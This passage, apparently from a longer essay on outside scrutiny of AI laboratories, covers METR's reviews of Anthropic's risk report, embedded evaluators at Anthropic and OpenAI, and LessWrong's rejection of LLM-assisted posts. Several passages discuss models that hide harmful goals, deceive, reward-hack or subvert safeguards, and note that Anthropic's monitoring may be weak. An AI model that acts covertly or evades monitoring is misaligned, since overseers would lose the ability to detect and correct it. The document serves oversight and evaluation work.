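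These scores should be useful to a regulator because the team at SaferAI published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of its 780 judgements. The team also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best competitor's practice on each criterion. A company can hardly call a measure impractical if a competitor has already promised it. But the team scored only what the policies commit companies to do, so a company with careful staff and a vague policy would score badly.

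Governments also call on evaluators directly. METR's president spoke to a Senate subcommittee about subjects including an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which METR had investigated (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). An invitation to testify shows that politicians want to hear from outsiders, but people who have seen evidence that isn't public are more likely to be invited.

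### Whether anything changes

Companies change their plans for many reasons, so it's difficult to show that an analysis caused a change. LeCun's recent slides don't mention hunger, pain or curiosity, which Byrnes had criticised as permanent drives for a machine. LeCun may have left them out because he found the criticism persuasive, or because a company selling software to factories has no use for a machine with such drives.

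The evidence is better when a company responds to a particular draft. OpenAI extended its legal protection for researchers after seeing an early version of the safe harbour proposal. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an argument in Anthropic's February risk report. The second took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. That suggests an outside review can help change a company's written argument, though a better argument doesn't necessarily make the company's models safer.

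Public scores may put reputational pressure on companies, especially those trying to recruit staff or influence regulators. Stelling and colleagues cite research supporting this, but they also found that some safety commitments had weakened between versions of a policy without a clear explanation. To find out whether scoring helps, researchers would need to compare changes on the criteria outsiders had scored with changes on similar unscored criteria.

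### Forums and journals

Many outside analysts publish on forums, where they can reach other safety researchers within hours. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how the field developed its own training programmes, funders and places to publish. Peer review was too slow for many of these researchers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

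Posting an analysis on a forum is fast, and it also allows public correction. When Byrnes misjudged which input LeCun's scorer would receive, a commenter on LessWrong corrected him, and readers can still see the exchange. A journal's reviewers might have caught the mistake before publication or missed it. Reviewing is unpaid and tedious, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT.

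Forum readers tend to share assumptions, friends and funders, which is a disadvantage. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Academics who study language have complained that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't read the mainstream literature. Other critics compare research on scheming AIs with the ape language studies of fifty years ago, when researchers who badly wanted to find language read too much into the apes' behaviour.

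Some academics are suspicious of AI safety researchers in turn. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared the reaction to them with how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the usual machine learning venues. The reasons they gave included already working with everyone they wanted to talk to and not knowing how to write such papers.

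The first answer makes some sense for a researcher at a well-connected organisation but much less for someone criticising LeCun, Silver or Sutton. That critic most needs to persuade machine learning researchers who may never read LessWrong. Much of the evidence on reception also leaves out forum posts. Reuel and colleagues excluded papers without peer review from their main search, and Strauss and colleagues counted only the companies' own posts. An analyst can partly address these problems by posting a draft on a forum, fixing what commenters find, and sending a shorter version to a conference. That would take more time, and few grants pay for it.

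Laboratories can also be insular. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and said this influenced which projects people took on. A former researcher there also said the company applied a much lower standard of evidence to optimistic claims than to pessimistic ones. These are anonymous recollections from one company, but if they are accurate, its published research will make its systems look safer than its unpublished research would.

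### A rejected post about AMI Labs

Forums also screen submissions. LessWrong automatically rejected a post, submitted by a newcomer in July 2026, that questioned the safety case for LeCun's approach and hence for AMI Labs. The writer had a background in military IT and security and said they were not a machine learning researcher.

The argument was about whether people could inspect the system. Researchers can partly read a language model's internal concepts because its internal activity influences which words it produces. LeCun's world model would predict future states in its own representation, with no words attached. A guardrail against harming people would therefore depend on internal states that nobody could confirm stood for "person" or "harm". Over long periods, the agent would also follow its trained critic, which is no easier to read. The writer was about 60% confident that the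 main point would survive informed criticism and asked readers to find the mistake.

Parts of this argument overlap with what Byrnes and his commenters had already discussed, but it is a reasonable challenge to a company that promises "controllable and safe" systems. The writer had also considered replies, the best of which seems to be that researchers may not have invented the right tools for reading world models yet. If they do invent them, most of the argument fails.

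The rejection notice referred to the site's conditions about help from language models. The writer had disclosed that the post grew out of long conversations with Claude, which proposed a draft that the writer then edited. A fuller notice, from August 2025, appears above another rejected post, Diaz's *My take on the problem* (2025). The moderators use this notice to describe a wave of posts written with language models that don't meet their standards. They reject all such posts from new users, and compare a first post to a college application, which should show that the person can think clearly without AI. People who think their post was rejected by mistake can appeal, but only if they wrote it themselves and didn't use a language model extensively to develop the ideas. The AMI Labs post could not have met those conditions.

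The moderators' best defence is that judging every post carefully would take too long. If one in 50 of these posts is worth publishing and a moderator needs 20 minutes to judge each one, finding one good post would take nearly 17 hours. They also warn that AIs "aren't actually a good judge of the quality of novel ideas", so a newcomer learns very little from a chatbot's praise of an argument.

The notice gives no evidence for that warning, however, and moderators who have to decide quickly will also reject some good work.

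The main objection to the policy is that it judges a post by how somebody wrote it, and writing without a chatbot doesn't make a bad argument better. The rule also puts honest writers at a disadvantage, because someone who hides a chatbot's help may get through if the site's detection system misses it. It is hard on people who write in a second language, although the notice suggests writing in their own language and using ordinary translation software. It also removes the quickest way for an isolated analyst to find out what is wrong with an argument.

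As a compromise, the site could ask newcomers for a short summary in their own words, along with the one claim they most want readers to check and a quotation from the source that claim depends on. A moderator could read that in two minutes. Chatbots can write summaries too, so the site would still need a way to deal with people who lie.

### Whether laboratories deserve more trust

Laboratories know far more about their own systems than outsiders do. They have the training data, incident records, internal test results, and staff who remember why a component was added. This knowledge seems a natural reason to give their risk assessments more weight, but laboratories also have an interest in what those assessments conclude, which can matter more than their knowledge.

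Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous. A laboratory and an outside analyst each assess it and either report low risk or give a warning. In this example, the laboratory almost never warns about a safe system, but it also reports low risk for most dangerous ones, because its tests miss problems or it interprets doubtful results in its own favour. The outside analyst knows less and raises more false alarms.

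| | Laboratory | Outside analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Reports low risk when the system is safe | 98% | 75% |
| Reports low risk when the system is dangerous | 70% | 30% |
| Correct overall | 84% | 74% |
| Reader's estimate of danger after a report of low risk | 15% | 9% |
| Reader's estimate of danger after a warning | 79% | 41% |

Laboratories are right more often than outside researchers, but their reassurances are weaker evidence because they would probably have said the same about a dangerous system. Their warnings are much stronger evidence than an outsider's. Readers should therefore take a company very seriously when it admits a problem, and when it offers reassurance, consider how likely it would have been to find and report a problem.

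METR reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which has a section on the danger that a model might have harmful goals and act on them. Anthropic bases its argument there on eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. The section also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's model.

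METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, so Anthropic might have reported low risk even if the risk had not been low.

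The difference in reasoning matters because models keep getting more capable. If good training keeps a model safe, the next one may be safe for the same reason, but if it is safe only because of its limitations, each improvement weakens the argument. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the case led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An analyst using only public sources would probably have judged the monitoring too generously. This supports giving outsiders more access. It also undermines the idea that readers should simply trust the party that knows most, since Anthropic knew about those examples when it wrote the public version.

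Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as fairly lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part. It removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions after Anthropic's comments. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but the public may never learn that a damaging review existed if a company blocks it, so a veto also affects how readers should interpret the reviews that do appear.

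In November METR reached a similarly mixed verdict on another section of the report, about AI systems that automate AI research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high, so a company that fails to notice it has crossed one can be unprepared for future risk even if it judges the current risk correctly.

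### What embedded assessors may see and publish

Both companies have since given outsiders more access. Older arrangements could be very restrictive. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June 2026, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, as METR (2026) stated at the top. The newer arrangements differ in length, access and freedom to publish:

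| Assessor and company | People and time | What they can examine | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools and information, much as an employee could | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Six people for four months | Training, tests and internal use of models, within an agreed scope | Public reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays; Apollo Research can explain the limits on its work |
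| Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | On-site team for six weeks | OpenAI's internal alignment tests after the main training | Independent findings, subject to OpenAI's redactions and requested delays |

Anthropic explained why it gives outside evaluators access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants to be accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious people or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see that information and publish evidence and conclusions. Evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but evaluators other than METR get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

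Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), published on the French technology site Clubic, emphasised that Anthropic couldn't silence METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) focused more on the redactions. It also reported a comment by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Outsiders can't repeat a test on an unreleased model, so they depend on METR to describe the test well.

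OpenAI's programme began with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out rules on project scope, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but thought the company appeared to be retreating from Altman's promise.

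A small outside team may learn more in six weeks from a narrow, agreed question than from looking around an AI company without one. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes a project to find out how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores it. But the company can also keep the team away from its worst problem by agreeing only to a scope that excludes it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports one safeguard, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which at least lets readers see where it couldn't look.

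In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued before the access began that METR would be no real check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges thought that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He also thought that METR had too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

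The point about authority seems right, since METR can publish a warning but can't stop a training run. Six people are also roughly a fifth of METR's full-time staff in 2025, so it couldn't do this at many companies. The worry about friendship is harder to judge. METR's October review was blunt, and it appeared while Anthropic still had a veto, but nobody can know whether reviewers with no friends at the company would have been blunter.

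### What remains for analysts without access

Embedded assessors could help everyone else by publishing what they find. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but speaks only for herself, argues for this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for auditors to certify anything, and that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can so other scientists can draw their own conclusions. This would also help outsiders identify weak or overly friendly evaluators, who could otherwise hide behind a confident summary. She believes METR came fairly close to this standard in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

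METR had much less success with its next big project at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers would want to see it.

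METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The table may be the most useful part for an analyst without access, because it shows which disagreements they might settle by reading more and which they can't settle until Anthropic provides more information.

Embedded assessment could also put outside researchers at a disadvantage if readers start to treat access as a qualification. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests on a finished model come too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess from a published paper. But an analyst can notice without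 working at Meta that LeCun never explained how to measure joy. For a design that exists only on paper, employee-like access would mostly mean access to the people who designed it.

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI also don't help outsiders study companies that haven't invited them in. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence are developing the designs that Byrnes criticised, and analysts who want to assess those companies still have to start with papers, talks and websites.

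Where access exists, outside analyses and laboratory assessments can support each other. Byrnes predicted that programmers would train away the visible signs of deception and think they had fixed the problem, but he couldn't check this from outside. Apollo Research's team at OpenAI plans to investigate whether training encourages models to subvert their safeguards and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The team could also record what engineers do when they find such behaviour, and publish how often they look for the cause before training it away.
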